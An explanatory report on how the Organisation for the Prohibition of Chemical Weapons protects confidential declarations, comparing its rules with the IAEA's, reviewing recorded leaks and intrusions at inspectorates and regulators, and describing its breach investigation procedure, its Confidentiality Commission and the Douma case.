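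Inspection results are shared less widely. Paragraph 2(b) covers general reports on verification but does not specifically list the report on each plant. If another government wanted the solvent factory's inspection report to settle a dispute, the Director-General or one designated senior official would have to confirm that the government needed it, and Britain would have to agree.

### Whether governments need the data

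The case for sharing declarations is that the treaty relies on governments to watch each other. Any member can ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection, and it may hold intelligence that the Secretariat lacks. A neighbouring country might know, for example, how much of an ingredient a plant had bought, but it would need to see the declaration to notice that this was far more than the plant's declared output required.

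The Secretariat can make some comparisons without showing anyone the underlying files. If an exporting country and an importing country report different quantities for the same trade, the Secretariat can write to them about the discrepancy. The OPCW sent discrepancy notes to 44 states through SIX in 2025. These comparisons do not replace national intelligence, but they reduce the number of people who need to see the full declarations.

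Wider distribution also increases the risk of a leak, even if each recipient is unlikely to leak. If each of the 35 governments independently had a 1% chance of leaking a batch, the chance of at least one leak would be about 30%. If all 192 other members received it, the chance would be about 85%. The real probability is unknown, and some governments probably protect the files much better than others.

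### What binds the receiving government

Article VII of the Convention requires each government to treat as confidential any data it receives in confidence from the OPCW. It may use this data only in connection with its rights and obligations under the Convention, so passing the solvent factory's figures to its own chemical industry would break the Convention. Under the Policy, a government should protect the data at least as well as it protects national information of comparable sensitivity.

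This standard depends on each country's laws. A government with strict secrecy laws has to apply them to OPCW files, while one with weak laws may meet the standard with much less protection. The Policy requires governments to take the legal and administrative measures they judge necessary, but it does not prescribe national penalties or compensation.

Governments must tell the OPCW how they handle its information if it asks. By mid-2022, only 123 of the 193 members had done so. The OPCW sends the request every year, but described this as only a modest increase since 2018. A government that has not answered still appears to be entitled to the declarations, because the need to know under paragraph 2(b) is unconditional.

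Under the terms for using SIX, the OPCW may suspend accounts that show suspicious activity, logs everything users do on the system, and may use the logs in investigations. Users may also be held liable under these terms for unauthorised disclosure. But the logs don't cover what happens to a file after a user downloads it, and from then on the OPCW depends on the government's own security. The company whose data is in the file is not a party to the terms.

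If a government leaked the data, the OPCW could attribute the breach to that state, and the dispute could go to the Confidentiality Commission.

### Release outside the OPCW

The Policy distinguishes sharing information with member governments from "release", which means giving it to anyone else, such as a journalist, a non-member country or another international organisation. The rules for release are much stricter.

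The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working if it does not relate specifically to any member state, and may also publish unclassified information about a particular state if that state has agreed.

The OPCW may need to give confidential information to another body in private, for example if it refers a case to the United Nations Security Council. The Director-General must first confirm that the recipient can protect the information, and should remove sensitive details the recipient does not need. The OPCW can also attach conditions, such as returning the documents after a set period or showing them only on a screen during a meeting.

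If the state concerned consents, the release can go ahead. Otherwise the Executive Council or the Conference has to decide. The Policy is unclear about whether they could overrule the state, because another paragraph requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent but bars the state from withholding it to avoid its treaty obligations. Governments make the decision in either case, so the solvent factory's owners could ask British officials to refuse, but the Policy gives them no say of their own.

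### How the IAEA's rules compare

The IAEA faced these questions first. Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991), written while diplomats were still negotiating the convention, examined nuclear safeguards and three arms control agreements as existing examples of how to protect confidential information.

The two organisations handle information similarly inside their secretariats. The IAEA classifies safeguards information by sensitivity and limits access to staff who need it for their work. A model protocol adopted in 1997 requires it to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which its Board of Governors approves and periodically reviews. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, does not give governments a set of classifications to choose from, but it lets a country keep especially sensitive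 design information on its own premises, where inspectors can examine it.

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Staff also sign undertakings to this effect, and their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave.

The main difference is that other governments see less. The 1972 agreement forbids the IAEA to pass information it obtains from safeguards to any state, except that its 35-country Board may receive specific information about a country if the IAEA needs to share it to do its job. The agreement has no equivalent of paragraph 2(b), so the IAEA does not send a nuclear plant's regular reports to other members in batches. Governments mostly receive the IAEA's conclusions and have to trust its analysis of the underlying data.

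This protects a plant operator's secrets better unless the IAEA has serious concerns about the country, in which case the Board may receive much more detail. The IAEA's reports on Iran, for example, have given the number and type of centrifuges at named plants and the size of the country's uranium stocks at each level of enrichment.

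## Recorded leaks and intrusions at inspectorates and regulators

Inspectorates have lost control of confidential information several times, and a government was usually responsible. Little of that information belonged to companies. The clearest cases involving company files happened at two regulators, the European Medicines Agency and the US agency that ran a database of chemical plants, which hold the same kind of data as the OPCW. Some cases are well proven, but others rest on one side's accusation, including most of Iran's allegations about the IAEA.

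### The Russian operation outside the OPCW

On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. They had arrived three days earlier on diplomatic passports and rented a car. The boot held equipment for breaking into wifi networks and capturing users' logins, with an antenna hidden under a coat. The Dutch government identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and expelled them the same day.

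In April 2018, the Netherlands expelled four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for trying to hack the Wi-Fi network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. It kept their equipment and made the case public in October, when the United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers. The four were back in Russia by then, so a trial was unlikely. Russia called the visit a routine trip, which is hard to reconcile with the Wi-Fi antenna found in their car.

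The Dutch government said it had stopped the men before they got into the network. A stolen login might also have been of limited use against the OPCW's offline network. Data held there, such as a solvent factory's operating temperatures, should therefore have been out of reach, but staff emails and lower-risk files might have been exposed.

### The laboratory finding on the Skripal poisoning

At the time, the OPCW was working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury that March. On 14 April, the day after the Dutch operation, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly quoted confidential findings from the Spiez laboratory, a Swiss government institute that analyses samples for the OPCW. He said Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that NATO countries had once held, and used this to cast doubt on Britain's accusation against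 Russia.

Lavrov had quoted a real finding in a misleading way. The OPCW explained four days later that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to check the quality of the analysts' work, and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

Russia had secretly obtained a copy of the Spiez report, according to Al-Bab's *Questions of Confidentiality*, a chapter of an online book about the disputes over chemical attacks in Syria. It remains unclear how. The four men in The Hague had planned to go on to Switzerland but never got there, so the copy presumably came by another route.

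The harm was mostly to public confidence in the evidence. The OPCW also had to reveal the contents of a control sample, which it normally keeps secret because such samples only work if laboratories cannot recognise them. Fernando Arias, who became Director-General that July, later told the Executive Council that he did not think public discussions between the Secretariat and member states were in the organisation's interest. Al-Bab interprets this as a reference to the Spiez affair. If a government quoted the solvent factory's figures at a press conference, the Secretariat might be just as reluctant to respond publicly on the owners' behalf.

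### American eavesdropping through the Iraq inspections

In the 1990s a UN member state used the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) as cover for spying. The Security Council had set up UNSCOM in 1991 to dismantle Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM had few staff of its own and borrowed inspectors and equipment from governments, above all the United States. It also installed cameras at Iraqi sites, with radio relays that sent the pictures to its Baghdad office.

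In March 1999 the *Washington Post*, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in this system and spent nearly three years recording Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned the previous August, made similar accusations. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. The evidence is good, but weaker than in the Dutch case, where the authorities seized the equipment.

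Iraq suspected the inspectors of helping to choose bombing targets. UNSCOM withdrew them just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq did not let inspectors back for nearly four years. It is hard to tell how much the spying contributed to Iraq's refusal, because Iraq had been obstructing inspections for years. Iraq received no compensation, but the Security Council required UNSCOM's successor to employ its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them.

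The OPCW's full-time inspectors and the host's equipment checks would make it harder to repeat the American operation, which depended on equipment left in place for years. They would offer less protection against an inspector who secretly reported to a home government.

### Iran's copies of IAEA documents

The IAEA told its members in a confidential report on 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, said nine days later that the matter dated back a few years. In NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a reporter asked whether these were actually Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency, and Grossi said no, mentioning documents from member states and the agency's own assessments.

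In its official reply, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran rejected the finding. It called the agency's language slanderous, complained that the agency had offered no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. The IAEA had stated its conclusion without publishing the evidence, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust the agency.

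Earlier reporting makes the finding more believable. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes Iranian documents which show that officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials annotated the reports and discussed how to respond to the agency's investigations, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They credited "intelligence methods" for getting the reports. The material seems to have reached Iran's senior political and military leaders, according to Iran International's *Iran Obtained Secret IAEA Documents That Helped Hide Nuclear Information* (2022).

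The newspaper got these papers through Israeli intelligence, which had acquired them in 2018 and had a strong motive to embarrass Iran. It is unclear whether they concern the same documents as the agency's 2025 finding.

If the papers are genuine, this leak undermined an inspectorate's purpose more than any other case here. An inspected party that can read the inspectors' file knows what they suspect and can prepare its story. The IAEA appears to have had no remedy except to complain. Western governments put a resolution about Iran to the agency's Board that June, but based it on other failings described in the same report.

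### IAEA reports that reach the press

The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists. On 27 February 2026 the agency sent members a report urging Iran to let it inspect all its nuclear sites, and its contents were public the same day (Cyprus Mail, *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections points at Isfahan*, 2026). Another confidential report was in the news by 4 June (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). The Associated Press saw a third on 13 November, the day the agency circulated it (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

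Member states are the most likely source of these leaks. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, complained that Western news agencies had published one report five minutes after the Board received it. Iran News Daily's *Leaked IAEA confidential report on Iran outrageous* quotes him as "absolutely sure" that the Secretariat was not to blame, and he accuses individual governments of trying to stir up feeling against Iran. Russia usually takes Iran's side there, so he had a motive to blame Western governments. The timing supports his claim, although a staff member could also have waited to leak the report until it was distributed.

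Iran has objected to leaks of confidential IAEA information since at least 2005, when it made a complaint that it recalled in a formal protest published by the agency fifteen years later. In December 2020 its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised legal action after Reuters reported from a confidential document that Iran planned to install three more cascades of advanced centrifuges at Natanz. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he complained that the agency's reports contained too much detail about inspections and that it had a poor system for sending them to members. The leaks continued. Iran's foreign ministry was still protesting about them on 15 November 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026).

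The IAEA later releases many of these reports itself, so a leak a few weeks earlier often does harm mainly by letting one side shape the first headlines. For example, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) is marked "For official use only" but is now on the agency's website.

The agency could try to trace the leaks by giving each government a copy with slightly different wording. It would then have to accuse a member whose money and votes it needs, which may be one reason the problem has lasted so long.

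These cases are a poor guide to the risk for trade secrets. Governments leak reports on Iran because journalists want them and the publicity is useful. Very few journalists would be interested in a solvent factory's feed rates, and anyone who wanted to profit from them would offer them privately to a competitor.

Information can also become widely known while the organisation still treats it as secret. The OPCW still does not name the country that asked to appear in its records only as "a State Party", but Al-Bab identifies it as South Korea.

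### Iran's accusation that the IAEA helped its enemies

Iran also makes a much more serious claim, that the IAEA passed Iranian secrets to Israel. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* summarises a report that the Iranian news agency Fars published on 10 June 2025, citing an unnamed intelligence source. The source said that Iranian agents had gained access to an Israeli archive, and that it showed the IAEA had secretly sent Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. The IAEA had also allegedly given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran released some of the documents, as Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes.

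The accusation came ten days after the IAEA accused Iran of holding agency documents, and two days before the Board voted to declare Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran therefore had a strong reason to discredit the agency at the time. The evidence is also weak, since Iranian intelligence obtained the papers and chose which ones to show.

Israel could have learned the scientists' names without the IAEA. A 2007 UN Security Council resolution publicly listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, and noted that the IAEA had asked to interview him.

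In September 2026 Iran said that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA had exposed information that others later used to sabotage nuclear sites under the agency's safeguards. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) gives no site, date or document. The claim is plausible in principle, because the leaked reports show which machines Iran is installing and where. But Israel and the United States have their own satellites and spies, and Israel acquired Iran's nuclear papers in 2018, so an outsider cannot tell whether a saboteur learned something from an IAEA report or already knew it.

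Two months later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi personally of passing information to Iran's enemies. The agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

Iran has a firmer factual basis for one narrower complaint. After the attacks on its nuclear sites, Grossi told interviewers that its uranium enriched to 60% was still there, partly under rubble. IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* quotes Iran's mission in Vienna as saying that discussing the location of its material was an unauthorised disclosure that might make the agency legally responsible. Nobody disputes that Grossi made such remarks, but they were probably too vague to reveal anything Iran had supplied in confidence. Still, a company would object if the head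 of an inspectorate discussed its stocks on television, even in vague terms.

### Vaccine files at the European Medicines Agency

The clearest theft of commercial secrets was from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. On 9 December 2020 it announced that hackers had broken into its systems while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had gained access to documents from their application, and Moderna reported similar access to its documents a few days later. The companies' own systems were not breached, but they had to give the EMA these files to sell a vaccine in the EU.

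In January 2021 some of the files appeared online. The EMA said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before posting it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. This added a second kind of harm, because the companies could hardly correct the altered passages in detail without confirming that the rest was genuine.

Journalists at the medical journal *The BMJ* also received some of the material. In it, a regulator raised concern that the share of intact RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, had fallen from about 78% in batches for clinical trials to about 55% in planned commercial batches. The companies fixed the problem before approval, but a rival could learn from such figures which step of large-scale manufacturing was difficult. The solvent factory's records contain similar information about yields and impurities.

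The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in March 2021, citing people close to the investigation, that Russian and Chinese spies had each broken into the EMA. Russia denied it. The EMA informed the affected companies and worked with the police, and it approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than two weeks after announcing the attack. If competitors did learn something from the breach, the companies would have trouble proving it, let alone estimating their losses.

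### The American chemical plant database

The second regulator, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is closer to the solvent factory's situation. It ran an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, where American plants entered details of their hazardous chemicals and their defences against terrorists. The chemicals that plants had to report included precursors of chemical weapons, so an American plant making thiodiglycol would probably have used the system.

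Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into the system through a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti and installed a web shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands on a server over the internet. CISA, which warns other federal agencies about such weaknesses, had already issued an emergency order about Ivanti's products on 19 January.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data. It said that the information was encrypted and that the attacker had no access to the keys. It nevertheless warned companies that June that the intruder might have seen several kinds of record:

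- surveys of the chemicals held at each site
- assessments of how vulnerable the site was to attack
- site security plans
- personal details of people whom companies had submitted for checks against terrorist lists
- user accounts.

This case is therefore a proven intrusion, but there is no proof of a leak. CISA told users to change any password they had also used elsewhere and asked companies to notify the people whose details they had submitted. Companies waited about five months for the official notice, although the press had reported in March that the agency had taken the system offline.

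The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so CISA could no longer inspect anybody under it, but it still held the programme's security plans when the attacker got in. A company that sends data to an inspectorate might reasonably ask when the inspectorate will delete it. The OPCW's open-ended classifications only govern how staff handle a file, and a company may care more about whether the file still exists.

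### Why theft by an inspector would leave little trace

None of these cases involves an inspector giving a company's recipe to a competitor, which is probably what most manufacturers fear. The closest case involving staff is the OPCW's finding that two former inspectors deliberately breached confidentiality in the dispute over a suspected chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, but the information concerned the investigation of the attack, not a company's secrets.

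Almost all of the OPCW's 40 recorded incidents were mistakes governments made in delivering documents, so they do not settle the matter either. OPCW staff can easily spot an unregistered envelope, but it is much harder for them to notice that a chemist has remembered a confidential detail such as a temperature.

The theft would also look like ordinary work at each stage. The inspector had permission to be in the control room, and the file log would show an authorised person opening a file they needed. Even if the solvent factory became suspicious, it would have other suspects, including former employees, equipment suppliers and customers who had analysed the product. Its owners might keep quiet, since a public complaint would reveal to the market that the secret was out.

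Even if the OPCW's records showed no thefts, inspectors could still have stolen 14 secrets during its 4,891 industry inspections. If companies noticed only one theft in 20, the chance of all 14 going unnoticed would be about 49%. The one-in-20 rate is only an assumption. If companies noticed one theft in two, the chance would be less than one in 10,000, so the strength of a clean record as evidence depends heavily on how often companies notice thefts.

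Intrusions by hackers are easier to detect than leaks by staff, because hackers leave traces on servers and sometimes post what they stole, as they did with the vaccine files. The public record therefore probably overstates the danger from outsiders relative to staff.

### Where the leaks came from

| Case | Source | What got out | Known harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW wifi, 2018 | Russian military intelligence | Nothing, according to the Dutch government | None | Expulsion, US criminal charges |
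| Spiez laboratory finding, 2018 | A member state, Russia | Part of a confidential analysis | Doubt about the Salisbury evidence | Public explanation by the OPCW |
| Iraq inspections, 1990s | American intelligence | Iraqi military communications | Damage to trust in inspectors | New inspectorate with its own staff |
| IAEA documents in Iran, reported 2025 | Iran, which denies it | Confidential agency documents | Iran could prepare for inspectors' questions | Complaint by the agency |
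| IAEA reports in the press | Probably member states | Reports on Iran's nuclear programme | Early publicity | Little visible effect |
| Douma investigation | Two former OPCW inspectors | Confidential investigation material | Dispute over the OPCW's findings | Internal investigation |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Hackers, possibly working for states | Vaccine companies' files | Altered and genuine files online | Police investigation |
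| US chemical plant database, 2024 | Unidentified hacker | Possibly plant security data | None confirmed | Warnings and password changes |
| IAEA and Israel (alleged by Iran) | IAEA, according to Iran | Letters and scientists' names | Assassinations and sabotage, according to Iran | None |

Leaving out Iran's accusation, governments account for five of the eight cases and staff for one. Governments may have been behind the vaccine hack as well. This makes sense because the inspectorates' most newsworthy secrets concern weapons, and governments have the means and the reason to seek those secrets. Governments also faced few consequences, though the Dutch caught four Russians with their equipment.

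The two regulators' cases are the most relevant to the solvent factory. Attackers took the vaccine makers' files from the database of a regulator that had good reason to protect them, without needing to visit a plant. Several bodies hold the factory's declaration, from the British National Authority to foreign governments, and an attacker could target whichever had the weakest security.

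## How the OPCW investigates a breach, and what its Confidentiality Commission can do

Part IX of the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality sets out the procedure for dealing with leaks. It puts the Director-General in charge of nearly every step, from the first suspicion to the sanctions. A government that disputes the outcome can ask the 20-member Confidentiality Commission to consider the dispute. The best-documented use of the procedure began in May 2019, when an internal document about a suspected chemical attack in Syria appeared online.

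### What starts an investigation

The OPCW Policy distinguishes a breach of confidentiality from a violation of the duty to protect information. A breach is any unauthorised disclosure, whatever the motive and whether or not it causes harm. A violation occurs when someone ignores the handling rules and creates a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing is disclosed. An inspector who emailed the solvent factory's flow diagram to a friend would commit a breach, while one who left it overnight in an unlocked car would commit a violation.

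The Director-General must investigate, even without a government's complaint, when there is "sufficient indication" of a violation. The Policy defines this as a reasonable belief, based on facts that can be stated, that a violation has occurred. The Director-General must also act when there is a reasonable possibility of a disclosure that could harm a commercial body or give a firm an advantage.

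A government that alleges a breach should do so in writing and, if it can, describe the information, the time and place of the suspected breach, and the damage. The Director-General has to investigate even if there is little evidence.

A company cannot demand an investigation, so the solvent maker, acting on its own, would need facts strong enough to count as sufficient indication of a breach. For example, it might point to a rival's patent application that repeats an unusual sequence of temperatures only the inspectors had seen. If those facts are judged insufficient, the Policy gives the company no way to challenge the decision.

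### The first review

The Director-General directs the investigation personally but can give the work to a senior official. It begins with a preliminary review of whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence, if true, for a reasonable person to conclude that a violation had occurred. If there is no prima facie case, the Director-General can close the investigation, and may first consult the government that complained. If there is a prima facie case and it affects a country's interests, the Director-General tells the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but needs that country's consent to give details.

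The investigators can then collect documents, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information they received. They can also consult representatives of the industry concerned, if a government nominates them. The solvent maker's engineers could best judge whether a rival's process came from theirs, but they could take part only after the Director-General had found a prima facie case, and only if British officials nominated them.

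Staff must supply factual information and governments must cooperate "to the extent possible", but the investigators may not coerce anybody. Part IX does not let them search a rival's offices or read a former employee's private email, where evidence that someone sold a recipe would most likely be.

### Interim measures

If the evidence implicates a serving employee, the Director-General can remove some of their duties, cut off their access to files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. The employee receives a registered letter stating the reasons and any right of appeal.

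The Director-General can also propose urgent steps to protect anyone whose interests might be harmed. If a government appears responsible, the Executive Council decides on those steps. If the suspect is a person or firm in a member state, the Director-General can ask that state for support, but sometimes needs the Council's approval first.

For a trade secret, this stage may matter more than the final report. A court that acted within days might stop a competitor from building a plant around the stolen process. But the Director-General cannot give orders to a firm and has to rely on the firm's government, which may welcome the firm's progress.

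### Two reports and the three-month mark

The Director-General writes up the findings in two versions. The full version sets out the facts in detail and goes only to those directly involved, including any accused staff and the government that complained. The other version leaves out confidential material and irrelevant private details. Any member state can ask for it, and the Director-General summarises it in an annual report to the Conference.

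An accused inspector can therefore read the full report, while the company whose secret leaked has no clear right to either version. An engineer whom investigators consulted might count as directly involved, but the Policy is unclear on this. The owners of the solvent factory would probably have to ask British officials what the OPCW found.

If the report finds a breach, it must assess how serious it was, based on whether the person acted deliberately, which obligations they broke, how much damage they caused or could have caused, and whether anyone gained from it, including a competitive advantage. An inspector who sold a recipe would rate as serious on every factor. If it finds no breach, the report should clear the accused.

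The Policy sets no final deadline for an investigation. If one is still running after three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone due to receive the full report, except the people under investigation. If obstacles look insurmountable, the Director-General can end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to take the case.

### What can follow a finding

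The response depends on who was responsible.

| Responsible party | What the Director-General can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving staff | Impose disciplinary measures under the staff rules | The employee can appeal |
| Former staff | Censure them in writing, bar them from OPCW jobs, or take away financial entitlements such as those in the staff savings fund | They have already left |
| Serving or former staff, after a serious breach | Waive immunity so that a national court can hear a case | Needs proof of individual responsibility and of damage |
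| A person or company in a member state | Look to that state for legal action | Depends on national law |
| A member state | Seek a full account of how it handled the information, and take the matter to the Executive Council | Depends on the state's cooperation |

The Director-General must also fix any weakness the investigation reveals in the Secretariat's procedures, and should propose changes to the Policy at the next Conference.

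Few of these measures would worry somebody who had already sold a valuable process. An inspector who had received €500,000 for the solvent recipe would lose little from a written censure and a ban from a job they had left. Losing savings would hurt more, and a criminal trial more still. But a trial requires a waiver of immunity, which the Director-General can consider only if the breach has caused damage, and damage may be the hardest part to prove when a rival quietly uses a stolen process.

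If the former inspector had moved to one of the four countries outside the Convention, the Director-General could ask the Executive Council or the Conference for authority to consult that country's government. The measures do not include compensation for the company, which the Policy leaves to governments.

### The Confidentiality Commission

Each member state may nominate one of its citizens to the Commission. The five regional groups of countries choose four people each, and the Conference appoints these 20 for two years. Nominees should know about relevant subjects, such as the chemical industry, data security, international law or settling disputes. Members serve as individuals, cannot hold another OPCW post or have a financial tie to the organisation, and must stay out of any dispute in which they have a conflict of interest.

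The Commission can take three kinds of dispute:

- disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW
- disputes between two member states that both choose to use it
- other confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it.

A company cannot bring any of these. If the solvent maker thought the Director-General had wrongly cleared an inspector, it would have to persuade Britain to complain. Britain would then have to try to settle the matter with the Director-General before asking for the Commission to meet.

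The Commission starts with mediation. The chair must offer it within 21 days of delivery of the statement of defence, under operating procedures last updated by the OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022). The Commission can form an advisory committee for the mediation, normally with one member from each region. If the parties settle, the Commission certifies the result and records their agreement.

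If mediation fails, the Commission investigates the facts or holds a conciliation hearing, in which it helps the two sides work out terms. It then has 30 days to issue a final report on whether a breach occurred, who was responsible, the nature and amount of the damage, and what should be done. It also sets a deadline for each side to respond to its recommendations. The members try to reach decisions by consensus. If they cannot, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the whole Commission, or 14 votes.

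The two sides do not have to follow the report, but an independent estimate of the solvent factory's losses would strengthen Britain's position in negotiations, and the company might find it hard to get one elsewhere. If the Commission recommended that the OPCW pay, the organisation could still cite the Annex, which exempts it from liability for breaches by its staff.

The Commission can make a binding decision only if two member states agree in advance to arbitration. Two governments that wanted to end an argument over leaked declarations might agree, but a government that had passed another country's figures to its own chemical industry would have little reason to. The OPCW is not a state, so this rule does not allow a binding decision against it.

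### Whether the Commission has ever heard a case

In 2016, after the Commission's 18th meeting, the OPCW said that nobody had asked the Commission to settle a dispute since its creation in 1997. It probably still has not heard one, but the public record is inconclusive. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* web page lists reports from only two meetings, in 1997 and 1998. Any dispute the Commission has considered should appear in the annual reports to the Conference, because the operating procedures require them to cover such disputes.

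Later statements point the same way. In May 2024 the OPCW's deputy head, Odette Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, spoke of preparing members for "any disputes that may arise", as they were about to practise conciliation and arbitration on a mock case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that helps settle international disputes, has been the Commission's registry since 1998, but its staff first helped with the exercise in 2024. Melono also told members that they would learn more about the registry agreement, which suggests that the registry had not recently handled a real case for them. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) records that the members met again on 29 October 2025.

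The Commission's lack of cases might mean that serious breaches are rare, but a government that finds one can also settle it privately with the Director-General, and a company that loses a secret may never find out. Most of the incidents the OPCW has recorded are governments' own mistakes in delivering documents, which give nobody a reason to bring a case.

Russia's use of a confidential laboratory finding in 2018 looks like the kind of case the Commission was set up for. The Director-General can investigate a government that appears to have misused OPCW information, and the Commission can take up any resulting dispute. The OPCW instead answered Russia with a public explanation.

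### The document about Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which had no mandate to assign blame, reported on 1 March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team found that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped gas cylinders on the town, killing 43 people (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*).

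Two inspectors who had worked on the case, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, objected to how the OPCW had reached its conclusions. Henderson had written a 15-page assessment arguing that two cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. On about 13 May 2019 the assessment appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which defended the Syrian government.

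According to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), the OPCW suspended Henderson two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end, and had him escorted from the building. Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018.

### The investigation

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened a formal investigation that July, after a preliminary enquiry. He put his deputy in charge and hired investigators from outside the organisation. The investigators interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff and outsiders, and examined emails and other electronic records. The findings are in the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

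The report cites "sufficient indication" as the grounds for the case and mentions no government complaint. The OPCW can therefore pursue a leak on its own initiative, which is encouraging for a company whose government will not complain. But Arias had an unusually strong reason to act, because the document had embarrassed the OPCW in public. He would be under less pressure to act on the theft of a solvent recipe.

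According to the investigators, Henderson contacted companies about an engineering study in July 2018 without permission, and the mission's team leader told him to stop. He then recruited professors at a university and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later he obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. Henderson told the official he would give the university only open-source material.

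Henderson met the professors twice while on leave, gave them a USB drive and used his personal Gmail account to discuss the work. When the investigators examined the drive, they found documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to know what was in it.

The findings on Whelan concerned his conversations and letters after he had left. The investigators concluded that he had discussed Highly Protected information about Douma with OPCW staff, some of whom had no need to know it. They also noted that in August 2019 he had tried to persuade staff to join his campaign against the final report.

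The investigators found that both men had committed serious, deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality. But they did not have enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website. Both men had refused to cooperate, and Henderson would not name the people he had shown it to. A government may have received a copy before the website did. Al-bab points out that on 26 April 2019, more than two weeks before the leak, Russia sent the OPCW a letter that made very similar points about the cylinders.

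The OPCW conducted 29 interviews over seven months but did not establish who had passed on a document whose author was known. A stolen recipe would probably be harder to trace, because investigators would have no published copy to start from.

The drive is more reassuring for companies. Once the investigators had it, they could prove that somebody had taken Highly Protected files out of the organisation, whatever that person claimed. But they examined it only because the professors had become part of the case, and a competitor that had bought a recipe would not volunteer such evidence.

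The investigation took more than six months, over twice the three-month mark, although the Policy allows for that. It led the OPCW to introduce compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, with a yearly signed statement of their duties, and to begin comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations.

### The sanctions and the two sides' accounts

The OPCW censured both men. Whelan (2026) says Arias also barred him for life from working for the organisation. Censure and a ban are two of the three measures the Policy allows against former staff, and Whelan does not mention the third, a loss of money. He says he was punished for his supposed contribution to the leak, but the published report is based on a different finding, that he had shared confidential information with staff who should not have received it.

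Arias told member states that the two men were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The OPCW argued that both knew only part of the investigation, because the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report. It said that Henderson had never belonged to the mission and had played a minor supporting role. Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report of mid-2018, after raising some concerns about a draft.

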